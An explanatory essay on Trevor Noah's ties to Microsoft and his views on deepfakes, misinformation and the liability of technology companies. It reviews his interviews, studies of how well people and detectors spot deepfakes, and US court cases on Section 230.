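# Trevor Noah on technology companies, AI power and regulation

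## Who is Trevor Noah in this debate, and how close is he to the companies he questions?

Trevor Noah is a South African comedian who hosted *The Daily Show*, an American satirical news programme, from 2015 to December 2022. He said when he announced his departure that his time was up after seven years, as Archie (2022) reported in *Trevor Noah will leave ‘The Daily Show’ after 7 years*. Since late 2023 he has hosted a weekly interview podcast, *What Now? with Trevor Noah*. The podcast bills its guests as celebrities, thought leaders, athletes and friends, and technology is only one of its subjects.

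Noah's interest in computers began long before either programme. He described its origins in 2022 to Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, on Smith's podcast *Tools and Weapons with Brad Smith*, in the episode *Who do you trust (when you don’t trust the news)?* His mother brought home a computer from an office clear-out, and the two of them worked out its text commands by trial and error. A school friend then taught him to assemble computers from parts, and he became a DJ through music software.

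Several terms come up when Noah talks about technology. Misinformation is false or misleading content, and disinformation is misinformation spread with the intent to deceive. A deepfake is video, image or audio made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they didn't. A recommendation algorithm is the software that decides which posts a social media user sees next, usually to keep that user engaged. Liability is legal responsibility for harm, which can force a company to pay damages or change its product. Concentration of power means that a few companies, people or states hold most of the control over a technology and its effects. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division and one of Noah's guests, uses "containment" to mean limiting the uncontrolled spread of very powerful technology.

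### The Microsoft connection

Brad Smith says he first met Noah in October 2016, when Noah came to Microsoft to talk about his memoir, *Born a Crime*. Smith interviewed him on stage and, having decided from the book that Noah was a "techie", offered him a private tour of the company's technology afterwards. Noah compared the day to *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, and Smith says he has come back regularly since. For *Backstage with Trevor Noah*, a short Microsoft video from that first visit, the company asked him what he would do if he worked there, and he chose research and development.

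The New York Post's *Trevor Noah’s ties to Microsoft under scrutiny after his glowing endorsements* (2024), which turned the relationship into a controversy, gives a less charming account of how it began. It says Microsoft hired Noah after he ridiculed Tay, a company chatbot that posted racist and sexually explicit messages within hours of its launch in 2016. Both accounts fit the same year. The Post reports the order of events but gives no evidence that the mockery led to the job.

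Noah's work for Microsoft is fairly well documented. LateNighter's *Trevor Noah’s Microsoft Ties Raise Conflict of Interest Concerns* quotes a November 2022 report in *The Hollywood Reporter* that he had been consulting for the company for six years and had applied for several patents through its product development team. In *Comedic Consultant*, an article for his newsletter Tedium, Ernie Smith (2024) found three patent applications naming Noah, two of them active. He inferred from the filings that Noah had worked on parts of what became the Surface Duo, Microsoft's folding two-screen device.

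The title Chief Questions Officer dates from 2022, most likely the second half of the year. The notes to Noah's July conversation with Brad Smith do not include it, and *The Hollywood Reporter* called it new in November (the date comes from Rolling Stone India's *Trevor Noah Explains Why He Didn’t Tell Anybody He Was Leaving* (2022)). Microsoft explains the title by saying that questions challenge assumptions and lead to breakthroughs (Kim_Brooks_MSP, 2024, *Microsoft and Trevor Noah*, a post on the company's community site).

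The most visible part of the job is *The Prompt*, a series of Microsoft videos. *Trevor Noah secures new 'odd' gig as host for Microsoft's YouTube show* (Fraser, 2024) described it as conversations with scientists and Microsoft staff. Microsoft's *Finding the next question with Trevor Noah* (2024) lists subjects including earlier cancer detection, monitoring the Amazon rainforest and childhood hearing loss. One guest discusses the open question of whether AI will help or hinder efforts to cut carbon emissions. Most episodes are closer to the one at the top of Microsoft's page *The Prompt with Trevor Noah*, in which Noah interviews a Microsoft vice president under the title "AI is sometimes the only solution".

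Microsoft probably pays Noah, since six years of product consulting would be an odd thing to do for free, but nobody has shown it. The Post wrote that he was on the company's payroll, and Ernie Smith repeated the word. Neither they nor LateNighter produced a fee, a contract or a confirmation from either side, and the Post admitted that it was unclear what the role involved. A Microsoft spokesperson told the Post only that the work "specifically excludes product promotion". That can be true of *The Prompt*, which doesn't sell laptops, even though the series promotes Microsoft as a company that does good with AI.

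Noah has another tie to Microsoft, which the critics missed and which is easier to prove. Brad Smith announced Microsoft as the technology partner of Noah's educational charity at its launch in South Africa in April 2018 (ITWeb, *Trevor Noah, Microsoft partner on digital literacy*, 2018). The partnership was still growing in May 2026, when the charity and Microsoft Elevate, a company programme, enlarged a fund for South African education projects (CivSource Africa, *Trevor Noah Foundation and Microsoft Elevate expand education innovation fund*). So even if Noah never took money himself, a cause he cares about has depended on Microsoft's goodwill for eight years.

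### An interview at Microsoft

Noah spent a week in May 2024 at Microsoft's CEO summit, where he interviewed Brad Smith for *What Now?* Smith's podcast republished the conversation with a full transcript as *Why AI Won't Destroy Us with Microsoft's Brad Smith*. It is the best example of how Noah interviews a powerful man he likes.

Noah began by praising Smith as "a deep thinker". He compared Smith's job to that of a head of state, saying Smith spent 120 days a year on the road making deals with governments that may distrust the United States. Noah asked what Smith understood about deal-making that world leaders did not.

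Smith replied that a French minister had told him he was worried about depending too much on Microsoft. Smith had reassured the minister that data centres do not come on wheels, so once built in France, they stay under French law. Microsoft's president had volunteered a government official's concern about the company's power, but Noah responded that Smith seemed to be an outlier who built bridges in a zero-sum world, and asked what had gone wrong with diplomacy.

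In two sharper questions later on, Noah asked where a global company's loyalty lies, and how it should act when its own sense of right and wrong differs from that of the country it is operating in. Smith answered with principles for wartime, saying that Microsoft defends countries against cyberattacks, does not carry out attacks itself, and stands up for civilians of every nationality. Those principles don't settle what Microsoft does when a government's law or demands conflict with the company's values, which was what Noah had asked, but he did not press the point.

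He then asked why social media companies play down their influence on elections while Microsoft considers it serious. Smith said that most people feel good about their work and find it hard to take in that it may be doing harm. The explanation is plausible, and Noah could have applied it to Smith himself, since Microsoft was investing heavily in AI and owns the social network LinkedIn. But Noah had already worded his question as though Microsoft was being candid while the social media companies were in denial.

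Smith then said officials often tell him they will regulate AI to avoid repeating their mistake with social media, and he asked whether anyone was going to fix social media first. Smith is president of Microsoft, an AI company, so an obvious follow-up was which AI rules Microsoft would accept. He might well have had an answer, since he had said earlier that governments absolutely should regulate. Noah instead asked about technology keeping people apart in their own rooms.

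Noah did more than offer compliments. He asked whether Africans and South Americans have good reason to see Russia differently from the way the West does, doubted that anyone could still stop deepfakes, and asked what happens to human purpose if machines do the thinking. But he did not ask about Microsoft's own power. He mentioned the crisis at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and said it had affected Microsoft, yet never asked about Microsoft's large stake in the company or what influence came with it. He also did not ask how much control a few cloud providers should have over the computing that AI needs. He ended by recommending Smith's book and calling him "my friend".

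### What listeners learned about the tie

A listener with no background knowledge would have learned only part of the relationship from that interview. Noah said that Smith had shown him around the world of Microsoft for years, "not even in a commercial way", because he loved technology. Smith mentioned that Noah had helped to invent and patent products. Neither man mentions the consulting in the transcript, or the title Chief Questions Officer, which Noah had held for well over a year. The episode notes that Smith's podcast reprinted omit them too. "Not even in a commercial way" may have been a fair description of the tours, but it was misleading as a listener's only guide to the relationship.

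The notes to *Sam Altman*, the December 2023 episode of *What Now? with Trevor Noah* in which Noah interviews OpenAI's chief executive, do not mention Microsoft either. The notes to Suleyman's September 2025 episode do, identifying Noah as Microsoft's Chief Questions Officer. This is a modest improvement, because many people never open the notes, and those who do cannot learn about the money, patents or charity from a playful job title. The change came after the bad press of July 2024, but the reason for it is unknown, and Noah did not reply to the Post's questions.

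### Does it compromise him?

Ernie Smith sees a conflict of interest in Noah's work for Microsoft. He concedes that Noah has never technically been a journalist, but says many viewers treated *The Daily Show* as journalism, and a journalist with a consulting contract would have disclosed it and handed Microsoft stories to a colleague. Noah interviewed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2017 and Brad Smith in 2019. Ernie Smith objects most to the interview with Sam Altman, which took place days after OpenAI's board had fired Altman as chief executive and then reinstated him, because Microsoft was deeply involved in that dispute. He also wonders whether Noah got his product work in exchange for friendly coverage, though he has no evidence that this happened.

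The Post also raised US consumer protection rules, which require people who endorse a product to disclose their connection to its maker. In 2019, Noah had included Microsoft's Surface Pro X tablet in a list of ten things he could not live without for *GQ*. *Trevor Noah loves his Surface Pro X*, on the Microsoft enthusiast site MSPoweruser, treated the choice as a fan's recommendation, which is the confusion such rules are meant to prevent. The Post is unreliable in places, however. It says Noah interviewed Brad Smith on *What Now?* in 2022, a year before that podcast began, probably confusing this with Noah's guest appearance on Smith's podcast. LateNighter also noted that the Post never claimed regulators were investigating Noah, and that Nadella and Smith had both appeared on *The Daily Show* to discuss their books.

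In his defence, his tie to Microsoft was never a secret. Besides the 2022 profile, Possible's *Trevor Noah on the future of entertainment and AI* (2023), a podcast episode from that March, has a segment listed as "Trevor's work with Microsoft". The work has also given him experience that most interviewers lack, which can help him ask better questions than a host who has only read the briefing. He has worked with product engineers, and he told Brad Smith that he sends complaints straight to the team behind Microsoft's voice dictation, for instance about how badly it recognises a South African accent. He builds his own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their user) and says he is shocked by how many chief executives reorganise their companies around AI without having used it seriously.

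But access does little for the audience if the host uses it to compliment his guests. Critics also don't need to prove a secret bargain. Noah enjoys the visits, counts Microsoft's president as a friend and runs a charity with the company's help, so he is likely to find certain questions awkward. The 2024 interview looks like an example, but it is only one interview, and Noah is warm with nearly everyone; he told Altman that he was "the Prometheus of this generation". Isolating Microsoft's influence would require comparing how he treats executives from its rivals. His silences about Microsoft are weak evidence of what he thinks, and his praise of its work needs support from other sources. There is less reason to distrust him on social media companies, although criticism of them does Microsoft very little harm.

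### Telling his questions from his views

Noah talks to a broad range of guests despite his tie to Microsoft. No more than about ten of the fifty entries that *What Now? with Trevor Noah* released between May 2025 and May 2026 have titles that suggest a technology topic. Since the programme began, he has talked to executives such as Altman, Smith and Suleyman, and to critics such as Tristan Harris, the technology ethicist who appeared in the documentary *The Social Dilemma*. His guests also include the journalists Kara Swisher, a veteran Silicon Valley reporter, and Hilke Schellmann, who investigates the use of AI in hiring. He has also talked to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that smartphones harm children, and the politicians Bernie Sanders and Pete Buttigieg.

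Noah's guests are so different that it is easy to find a clip of him appearing to believe almost anything, but asking a question doesn't commit him to a view. When he asked Brad Smith whether the genie was already out of the bottle on deepfakes, he introduced the doubt as what "someone listening" might think, so it would be wrong to quote it as his own forecast. His agreement on air is only slightly better evidence, because a good host nods along to keep a guest talking. Sometimes he does include his own view in a question. For example, he told Smith that AI's potential seemed "scarily infinite" and attributed this to his own optimism, so the
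 remark can loosely be counted as his view.

The best evidence of Noah's own views is an argument he builds himself, with reasons and examples his guest did not supply. The clearest case is an argument he raises unprompted, but one he makes in answer to a question can also count. In the 2022 conversation on Microsoft's podcast, Smith, the company's president, asked Noah what he would tell Congress. Noah answered at length with his own argument about the responsibility of social media companies, so he was willing to argue for regulation in front of a technology executive.

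Where Noah's words were published matters even when they are certainly his. In an issue of *Signal*, a magazine that Microsoft publishes, he listed eight reasons to be cheerful about 2026. One was AI in schools, provided that a teacher supervises it, about which he said, "I don't see a downside". The feature is good evidence of what gives him hope, and nothing suggests that he was insincere. But it is poor evidence of how much he worries, because the magazine had asked him only for reasons to be optimistic and Microsoft supports his charity's work on AI in South African schools.

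## What does he fear from deepfakes and misinformation?

Noah explained his worries most fully in July 2022, five months before he left *The Daily Show*, in the *Who do you trust (when you don't trust the news)?* episode of Tools and Weapons. He barely discussed AI. He was afraid that people would stop agreeing on what had happened, and he blamed the way websites and social media make money. He later argued that deepfakes would make this existing problem worse.

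### An agreed reality

Noah likes arguing. His mother encouraged him to challenge her whenever he had a fully formed opinion, and he told Brad Smith that he came from a culture where people could argue about everything. But they agreed on the facts. He thinks this began to change around the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American election. Within eight or nine months, as he remembers it, people went from disagreeing about the news to disagreeing about whether it had happened. He started reading several news sources because each described a different reality.

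When Smith asked what he would tell Congress, Noah used a traffic light to explain why this matters. Drivers stop cars weighing thousands of pounds when the light changes colour because everyone has agreed to, and Noah thinks a society depends on agreements like this.

The example is memorable but not quite right, because red means stop only by convention, while vaccines exist whether or not people believe in them. Noah's remark about vaccines in the same interview is a better example. He said people can argue about whether to take a vaccine, but they can't have that argument with someone who thinks vaccines aren't real.

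Noah doesn't want everyone to think alike. On a visit to the Rodin museum in Paris, he realised that one person can stand in front of a sculpture and see a smile while another stands behind it and sees only hair. They can quarrel or walk round to look from the other side, but walking round helps only if they are looking at the same sculpture.

Noah thought the stakes were so high that he wondered aloud whether society would last long enough to face the worst of climate change. He said the greatest atrocities begin when somebody convinces one group of people that another group isn't human, and he worried about a social media feed telling people this about their neighbours. His historical examples, the Nazis and European colonisers, needed no social media, and he accepted that misinformation is as old as time, so the problem didn't begin with the internet. But he said he used to come across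 falsehoods by chance, and now they seemed targeted and impossible to escape.

### Clicks, feeds and labels

In Noah's account, the first change came when websites began to earn advertising money from each click. A site could then profit from a story about a man beating a bear with his bare hands, whether or not it had happened, and the most outlandish stories earned the most. This clickbait usually sat at the bottom of a page, where readers had to look for it. Social media then moved it to the top of the feed, where people saw it first when they opened the app.

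Noah said that people are most vulnerable to misinformation when they identify with a label or group, because they then judge a claim by who made it before they consider whether it is true. He noticed this in himself on Twitter. When he tried to cover up the author's name before reading a post, he caught himself trying to guess who had written it so that he would know what to think. He also thought that people with good libraries and fast internet have some protection.

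Noah doesn't think this susceptibility is bad in itself, since children have to trust their parents to survive. But he asked Smith to imagine a father who offers his son a Coke because Coca-Cola has paid him to. People would be outraged if brands could pay parents to steer their children, he said, yet social media does something similar. Users trust it to show them what is going on, but it amplifies whatever keeps them engaged.

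The comparison works well for hidden motives but less well for trust. A small child can't choose another father or learn to doubt this one, while adults can delete an app, and many already distrust what they see there. The comparison also applies beyond social media. Someone who listens to Noah interview a Microsoft executive without knowing about Noah's own work for Microsoft is in a position a little like the boy's.

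Noah concluded that a lot of falsehood isn't malicious. He said there were some hostile actors, but many people were just making up stories to get clicks and money. He offered no figures, but a recent case fits his account. NPR's *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?* (2026) describes a wave of AI videos in which the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel appears to comment on the day's politics, though he was on his summer break. Some of the videos had hundreds of thousands of views, and one viewer thanked him for "speaking the truth". Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College who analyses deepfakes, told NPR that the makers might have ideological reasons or might simply want advertising money. The makers didn't answer NPR's questions, so their motives aren't publicly known.

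Labels probably help these videos too. Most regular viewers of late-night shows are Democrats, and many of the fakes mock Donald Trump, so a viewer may like both the speaker and the message before noticing the odd gestures.

### Can people still believe their eyes?

At the 2024 Web Summit in Qatar, Noah applied the same worry to AI. *Trevor Noah: Seeing is no longer believing* reports that he told the audience people used to say "don't believe it until you see it", then asked whether they could now believe something they had seen with their own eyes. He expected deepfakes and misinformation to leave people not knowing what to believe.

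He took up the question again in *Detecting political deepfakes with AI*, an episode of his Microsoft video series, *The Prompt*. He appears with Oren Etzioni, the founder of TrueMedia.org, which worked on detecting deepfakes. The episode starts with a quiz on which items are real and which are artificial, then turns to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits one's existing beliefs. Noah had made a similar point about labels.

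Researchers have run much larger versions of that quiz, with very different results. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), Pavão had 165 people sort real photographs from AI images. They were right only 54% of the time and barely improved with practice. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people recognised 76% of AI images. The choice of pictures explains much of the gap. Pavão chose difficult ones, while accuracy in the other experiment ranged from 32% on the most convincing AI image to 99% on the most obvious. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine earlier studies of faces. In many of them, untrained people did little better than chance on high-quality fakes.

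Three experiments tested video, which is closer to what worries Noah. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips, half of them real. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people made 780 judgements, half about real videos and half about deepfakes. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, used silent five-second clips of one person speaking, as in an interview or an official statement.

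| Experiment | Material | Fakes called fake | Real items called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* | Images | 76% | 26% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Video scenes | 57% | 36% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Deepfake videos | 72% | 21% |
| Shykula and colleagues | People speaking | 53% | 24% |

The last column matters as much as the one before it, because someone who couldn't tell the difference at all would call real and fake clips fake equally often. Viewers in the study by Shykula and colleagues called fake videos fake more than twice as often as they called real ones fake. Shykula and colleagues describe their 53% as near chance, and their paper's full title says that we cannot tell fake from real anymore, which is too gloomy given that difference.

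Still, newer fakes seem harder to spot. The same researchers found that people caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other recent collections, which contain more face swaps and talking heads and fewer scenes generated from scratch. In the experiment by Sarfraz and colleagues, people called clips from Google's Veo 3 video generator fake 43% of the time and real clips fake 36% of the time, so they could hardly tell the two apart. But the experiment used only six Veo clips, and its designers had picked the best of several attempts.

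Viewers can't rely on their own confidence to tell whether a video is real. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* were as confident when judging deepfakes as when judging real videos, but they were wrong more often about the deepfakes.

### Is the genie out of the bottle?

In the 2024 interview republished by Tools and Weapons with Brad Smith, Smith warned that criminals would soon imitate a granddaughter's voice to get money from a grandparent. Noah said this was already happening and asked whether it was too late to stop it. Smith replied that there is always a way to combat it, though never with complete success. He proposed using AI to detect AI and educating the public, noting that people have already learned to ignore emails from strangers promising a million dollars.

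The first half of that answer no longer holds up well. Shykula and colleagues tested nine published deepfake detectors on their new videos, using a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The detectors scored between 44 and 70, compared with 76 to 94 on an older style of fake. The researchers examined two detectors more closely and found that both did worse on videos from commercial generators than on those from open-source ones.

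All nine detectors were trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, so the test mostly shows that they perform poorly on kinds of video that weren't in their training data. It doesn't prove that detection is hopeless. Companies can also put a hidden watermark in what their generators produce, as Google does with Veo 3, but a forger can choose a generator whose maker doesn't add one.

Public education looks more promising, if it teaches people to check where a clip came from. That kind of check exposed a TikTok video that appeared to show Arne Slot, then Liverpool's manager, berating a referee after a match against Everton. DUBAWA's *TikTok video showing Slot berating referee after Everton's late equaliser manipulated* (2025) reports that a deepfake detection tool found nothing wrong with the video. The fact-checkers instead found the original interview, which a broadcaster had posted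 three weeks before the TikTok version appeared. They also pointed out that the referee had sent Slot off, and that league rules bar managers who are sent off from giving post-match interviews. Few people would check a football clip on their phone this thoroughly.

### The "dark age"

In *Will AI Save Humanity or End It?*, a September 2025 episode of *What Now with Trevor Noah*, Noah told Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman about a fake football interview he had seen. After a match between Liverpool and Arsenal, a friend had sent him an AI-generated clip of Arsenal's manager, Mikel Arteta, harshly criticising his team and himself. Noah thought it was "beyond good". English is Arteta's second language, so Noah couldn't rely on the small oddities of speech that might have given away a fake of a native speaker.

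Fake football interviews were already popular. Seven months earlier, DUBAWA's *TikTok video showing Haaland apologising to Arteta, manipulated* (2025) had examined one in which the Manchester City striker Erling Haaland begged to join Arsenal. The video had more than 271,000 likes and 96,000 shares. Some commenters recognised the AI, while others mocked Haaland for something he hadn't said.

The Arteta clip made Noah doubt other things, including articles and voice notes from people he knows. He was right to worry about the voice notes. Sarfraz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. Noah asked Suleyman whether this could lead to a kind of dark age, in which people shut themselves off because they can't believe anything they see or hear.

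Suleyman said that people on social media were already reacting partly in this way, and that some of it was healthy. He said people should be sceptical of the information they receive, of AI models and of the companies that build them. He distinguished scepticism, which means asking hard questions and facing the answers, from cynicism, which means giving up and doing nothing. He said there would be no dark age and predicted the most productive few decades in human history.

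The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't help much with the Arteta clip, because a sceptic has to be able to find an answer and Noah was asking what happens when people can't. Suleyman had also changed the question from whether people can trust a video to whether they should be hopeful about technology, which is easier for an AI executive to answer. Noah said he agreed and moved on to work.

Participants in the experiments accepted between 64% and 79% of the real material even though the researchers had asked them to look for fakes, so the results don't show people believing nothing. Sarfraz and colleagues report a general bias towards assuming that videos are synthetic, but their own figures don't support this. Half of their clips were AI-generated, and people labelled slightly under half of all the clips as AI. People were mainly suspicious of real nature footage, which they took for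 AI about half the time.

Even moderate suspicion could do a lot of damage in a feed where most videos are real. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 videos are fake, and people judge them as accurately as the people Shykula and colleagues tested. They would catch about 26 of the fakes but also reject about 228 real videos, so nearly nine in ten of the videos they rejected would be real. The figure of 50 is invented, and people scrolling through a feed are probably less suspicious than people taking a test, so they would reject fewer real videos and fall for more fakes. But the example shows how Noah's dark age could begin with people trying to be careful.

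Warning people about deepfakes may also make them too sceptical of real material. Sarfraz and colleagues cite earlier research on political deepfakes in which awareness of manipulation had this effect. Their own experiment can't confirm it, because they asked every participant "real or AI-generated?", which is itself a warning. A proper test would show the same real videos to people who had been warned and people who hadn't.

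### Harm to the person in the video

Noah has also spoken about the harm a fake can do to the person it depicts, even if no viewer is fooled. In October 2025, shortly after OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2, he told GeekWire that using people's likenesses without permission would not end well (*Trevor Noah says AI-powered video generators like OpenAI's Sora could be disastrous*, 2025). He wanted the United States to catch up quickly with Denmark, which had introduced legislation to give people ownership of their digital likeness.

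Noah may since have been the target of a deepfake himself. While hosting the Grammy Awards in February 2026, he joked that the rapper Nicki Minaj was absent because she was still at the White House with Trump, as PBS's *Trevor Noah draws Trump's ire after Grammys jokes about the president* (2026) confirms. Joburg ETC's *Sorry, Not Sorry?* (2026) reports that an AI video then spread in which Noah appeared to insult Minaj and refuse to apologise. Joburg ETC is a local website whose evidence that the video was fake comes from unnamed people close to the production, so the story is plausible but not established.

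### Elections

Noah's fear for democracy is harder to test. In 2022 he told Smith that he didn't want "another Brexit", by which he meant people voting, whichever way they chose, without knowing whether a video was real. The detection experiments don't measure votes, and a voter can believe a fake and still vote as planned, especially if it flatters a candidate the voter already likes.

The tools for making political fakes are available. Shykula and colleagues made their videos of official statements with three open-source models instead of commercial generators, because the commercial platform's rules restricted such videos.

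Smith gave Noah a reason to doubt that deepfakes were the main danger, at least in May 2024. He said that Russian influence operations sometimes used them but more often did not. They needed a story just plausible enough to be true, and social media to spread it. Smith's company tracks these operations, so he was in a good position to know, but he was speaking before the American election that November and before the latest video generators. He also repeated a remark he attributed to someone who had talked with the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, that the aim was to persuade people that no one is trustworthy. A false story can do that without video.

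## What does he think technology companies should answer for?

Noah thinks a company deserves some of the blame when its algorithm shows people falsehoods and somebody gets hurt. He made the case most fully in the 2022 Tools and Weapons interview, when Brad Smith asked how to keep the good in social media while reducing misinformation and Noah answered by talking about cars.

### Cars and aircraft

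Noah thought software companies concentrate on features and don't ask often enough how somebody could misuse them. In the car industry, he said, people wanted airbags, then side airbags, anti-lock brakes and cars that stop by themselves, and a few stories about a stuck Toyota pedal were enough to make the industry change everything. He said cars are now safer than ever and their makers keep improving them. He also pointed out that airports have searched and scanned passengers ever since two planes flew into buildings on September 11.

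Neither example quite supports him. Toyota faced much more than a few bad stories. It recalled millions of vehicles, and in 2014 it paid $1.2 billion to settle a US criminal investigation into what it had told the public about the defects. The September 11 planes had no defect. Hijackers misused them, and governments ordered most of the changes that followed. Noah was also a little unfair to software, since companies such as Microsoft release security fixes every month. They are slower to fix a feature that works as designed but hurts people.

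A case from December 2025 would have been a better example for him, because two carmakers had to pay for making other people's crimes easy. Hyundai and Kia had sold cars that were easy to steal. In a settlement that the California Attorney General's Office announced, they agreed to install a free security update and compensate eligible owners whose cars thieves had damaged.

Smith pointed out that governments had to make carmakers install seat belts and airbags, and that the carmakers fought it. He said Microsoft also fought the government in the 1990s, but that looking back, the changes it had to make left it a better company. Noah agreed. The Microsoft example is a loose comparison, because the government was objecting to how the company treated its competitors, not to an unsafe product. Still, it is useful to have the president of a technology company admit that firms like his may resist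 changes they later approve of.

Brad Smith was easier on the industry in his 2024 interview with Noah on Tools and Weapons. He told Noah that Facebook did not weaponise social media, "but the Russians did", and that the idealists who built it had not seen this coming. Hyundai could have used the same reasoning to blame the thieves who stole its cars.

### What he would tell Congress

When Smith asked what he would say to Congress, Noah said politicians should first stop treating this as a partisan issue, because their job is to preserve and improve society. Then they should look at what the companies are doing "beyond what they say they're doing".

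Noah expected the companies to resist regulation, and compared them to his dog, which fought him when he tried to take a thorn out of its paw. He thinks the government has to set boundaries, as a parent does, so that businesses can grow without destroying everything. He therefore thinks Congress should examine the companies' incentives, such as the advertising money they earn by keeping people engaged.

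But he said the key was responsibility. Governments decided that a company selling a "torpedo" that flies down the freeway at a hundred miles an hour might have some liability if something goes wrong. They could have made the car entirely the buyer's problem once it left the showroom. He asked Smith to imagine a 15-year-old whose feed keeps showing him false things, and who then kills many people. He suggested you could argue that a company that designed an algorithm for that one person is partly at fault. Boeing has responsibility when a plane crashes, and he saw no reason to treat a social media company differently.

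Noah did not specify what the responsibility should consist of. Carmakers must meet safety standards before they sell a car and can be sued after it hurts someone, and his examples mix the two. A standard needs a test, such as how well a car protects a dummy in a crash. A test for whether a feed is truthful is much harder to write without putting an official in charge of deciding what is true. A lawsuit avoids that problem but can only be brought after someone is hurt.

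He also worried about what happens if companies bear no responsibility. One day, he said, someone will do something terrible and claim not to be responsible because a feed tricked them. Holding companies liable might not prevent that claim, since a defence lawyer could cite the ruling against the company. But a civil court can make a company pay part of the damages without making a killer any less guilty of murder.

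### The side the maker does not see

At a 2023 summit of the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, Noah said that every object has a side you can see and a side you can't, LaCasse reports in *Trevor Noah warns of 'unintended consequences' of tech at GPS23*. He said creators of technology see the side they want to see and sometimes forget to check the side that may "hurt somebody".

His example was apartheid South Africa, where he grew up. The government required Black South Africans to carry passbooks that dictated where they could go and when, and it ran a large network of informants, one of whom lived next door to his grandmother. He said this had created pervasive distrust. He said Americans tend to use surveillance to beat a competitor or solve a social problem, and don't realise often enough "how it can be flipped on them". His interviewer was Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs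 the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. She said American police had already used facial recognition on Black Lives Matter protesters and had arrested innocent people it misidentified.

Noah advised technology companies to grow sustainably, like someone who keeps a tree healthy so that it keeps bearing fruit. He warned that customers will turn on companies that squeeze everything out of them. That may be true of a shop, but it is less convincing for a social network, because users who quit would have to leave all their friends behind.

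The speech was gentler than his advice to Congress, because a maker who forgets to look has only been careless. This difference often matters in law. Carelessness can be enough for a negligence claim if the harm was foreseeable, but a company that knew of a danger and hid it faces much more serious legal consequences. Liability could also give Noah's forgetful makers a reason to look at the hidden side, because they would expect to pay for it.

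He blamed companies more bluntly in a March 2023 interview with Possible. One of its hosts, Reid Hoffman, co-founded LinkedIn and sat on Microsoft's board. Noah said of the fear that AI will take people's jobs, "you're not afraid of AI, you're afraid of the companies and the employers". He thought employers would look for any excuse to replace people, and that "the boogeyman is capitalism". Santa Cruz Works' *Navigating the AI Landscape* quotes the passage at length.

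Noah compared AI to the tractor, which let one driver do the work of about twenty farmhands. That example doesn't fit well with blaming employers, because a farmer who kept all twenty out of kindness would have had to compete with neighbours who didn't. The technology mattered as well as the farmer's motives. Noah's remedy didn't depend on better employers either. He admired a Swedish official who had said that Sweden protects workers, not jobs. Under that approach, the state rather than the employer looks after people when their jobs disappear.

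### What users post and what platforms push

Noah's argument about feeds depends on the difference between what people post on a platform and what the platform pushes to them. A listener's paraphrase of the Possible interview attributes this distinction to him, though the wording may not be his. The idea is his, because he had already stressed to Smith that the algorithm was actively sending the 15-year-old false information.

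In the United States, a 1996 law called Section 230 bears on this distinction. Brookings (2025), in an episode of its TechTank podcast, describes the law's first part as a shield that usually protects platforms from liability for content that comes from someone else, even when it is false or harmful. A person can sue whoever wrote a false post, but usually not the site that carried it. The shield covers social media, search engines, comment sections, review sites like Yelp and marketplaces like Etsy.

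Noah asks whether Section 230 should still protect a site once it has picked a post for a particular person. American appeals courts have disagreed about this. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after trying a choking "challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. The court took a view very close to Noah's, ruling that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression and so Section 230 did not protect it.

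*M.P. v. Meta* (2025) reached the opposite result in a case that closely resembles his story about the 15-year-old. Dylann Roof murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston in 2015. One victim's daughter sued Meta, arguing that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise Roof. A different appeals court ruled that selecting and arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them, so the shield applied. The Supreme Court could have settled the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) but decided the case without doing so.

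Some families have got round the shield by suing over a platform's design. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) would be a good example for Noah because it involves a real car. Three young men died in a high-speed crash, and their parents blamed a Snapchat filter that showed how fast a user was moving. The court let the claim proceed because Snap had built the filter itself and the claim didn't depend on anyone's post. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms, in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child.

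Design claims are better suited to addiction than to misinformation. A lawyer can challenge endless scrolling without mentioning what users saw, but Noah's 15-year-old does harm because of the content of the posts he saw. Noah would have to rely on the reasoning in *Anderson*.

### Three difficulties

Even without Section 230, a platform could argue that the First Amendment protects its feed. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that choosing and arranging posts can be expression, much like editing a newspaper. This is a problem for people on Noah's side, because if a recommendation is the platform's own speech, the platform may lose Section 230's protection for other people's speech but gain a constitutional defence for its own.

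That defence has limits, because the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud and the court in *Moody* said it was not addressing feeds that respond only to how users behave. Noah was describing a feed like that. A company doesn't seem to express an opinion by showing people whatever they are likely to click on.

Causation is a bigger problem for Noah. When a brake fails, an engineer can usually examine it and explain the crash. But millions of teenagers see false and hateful posts without killing anyone, and a boy who does kill may also have had a gun, a grievance and friends who encouraged him. In *M.P. v. Meta* the court also found that the daughter hadn't alleged a close enough link between the algorithm and the murders. Noah's word "partially" helps his case because courts can divide responsibility, but the family would still have to show that the feed made a real difference. The most useful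 evidence would be records of what the company recommended and what its researchers had warned about.

Liability might also hurt small companies more than large ones. Boeing and Meta can afford years of lawsuits, while a hobbyist who runs a forum might close it after the first legal letter. Section 230 lets such people get many cases thrown out early. Sites that stayed open might delete anything controversial to avoid being sued, which would leave less room for the arguments Noah wants people to have.

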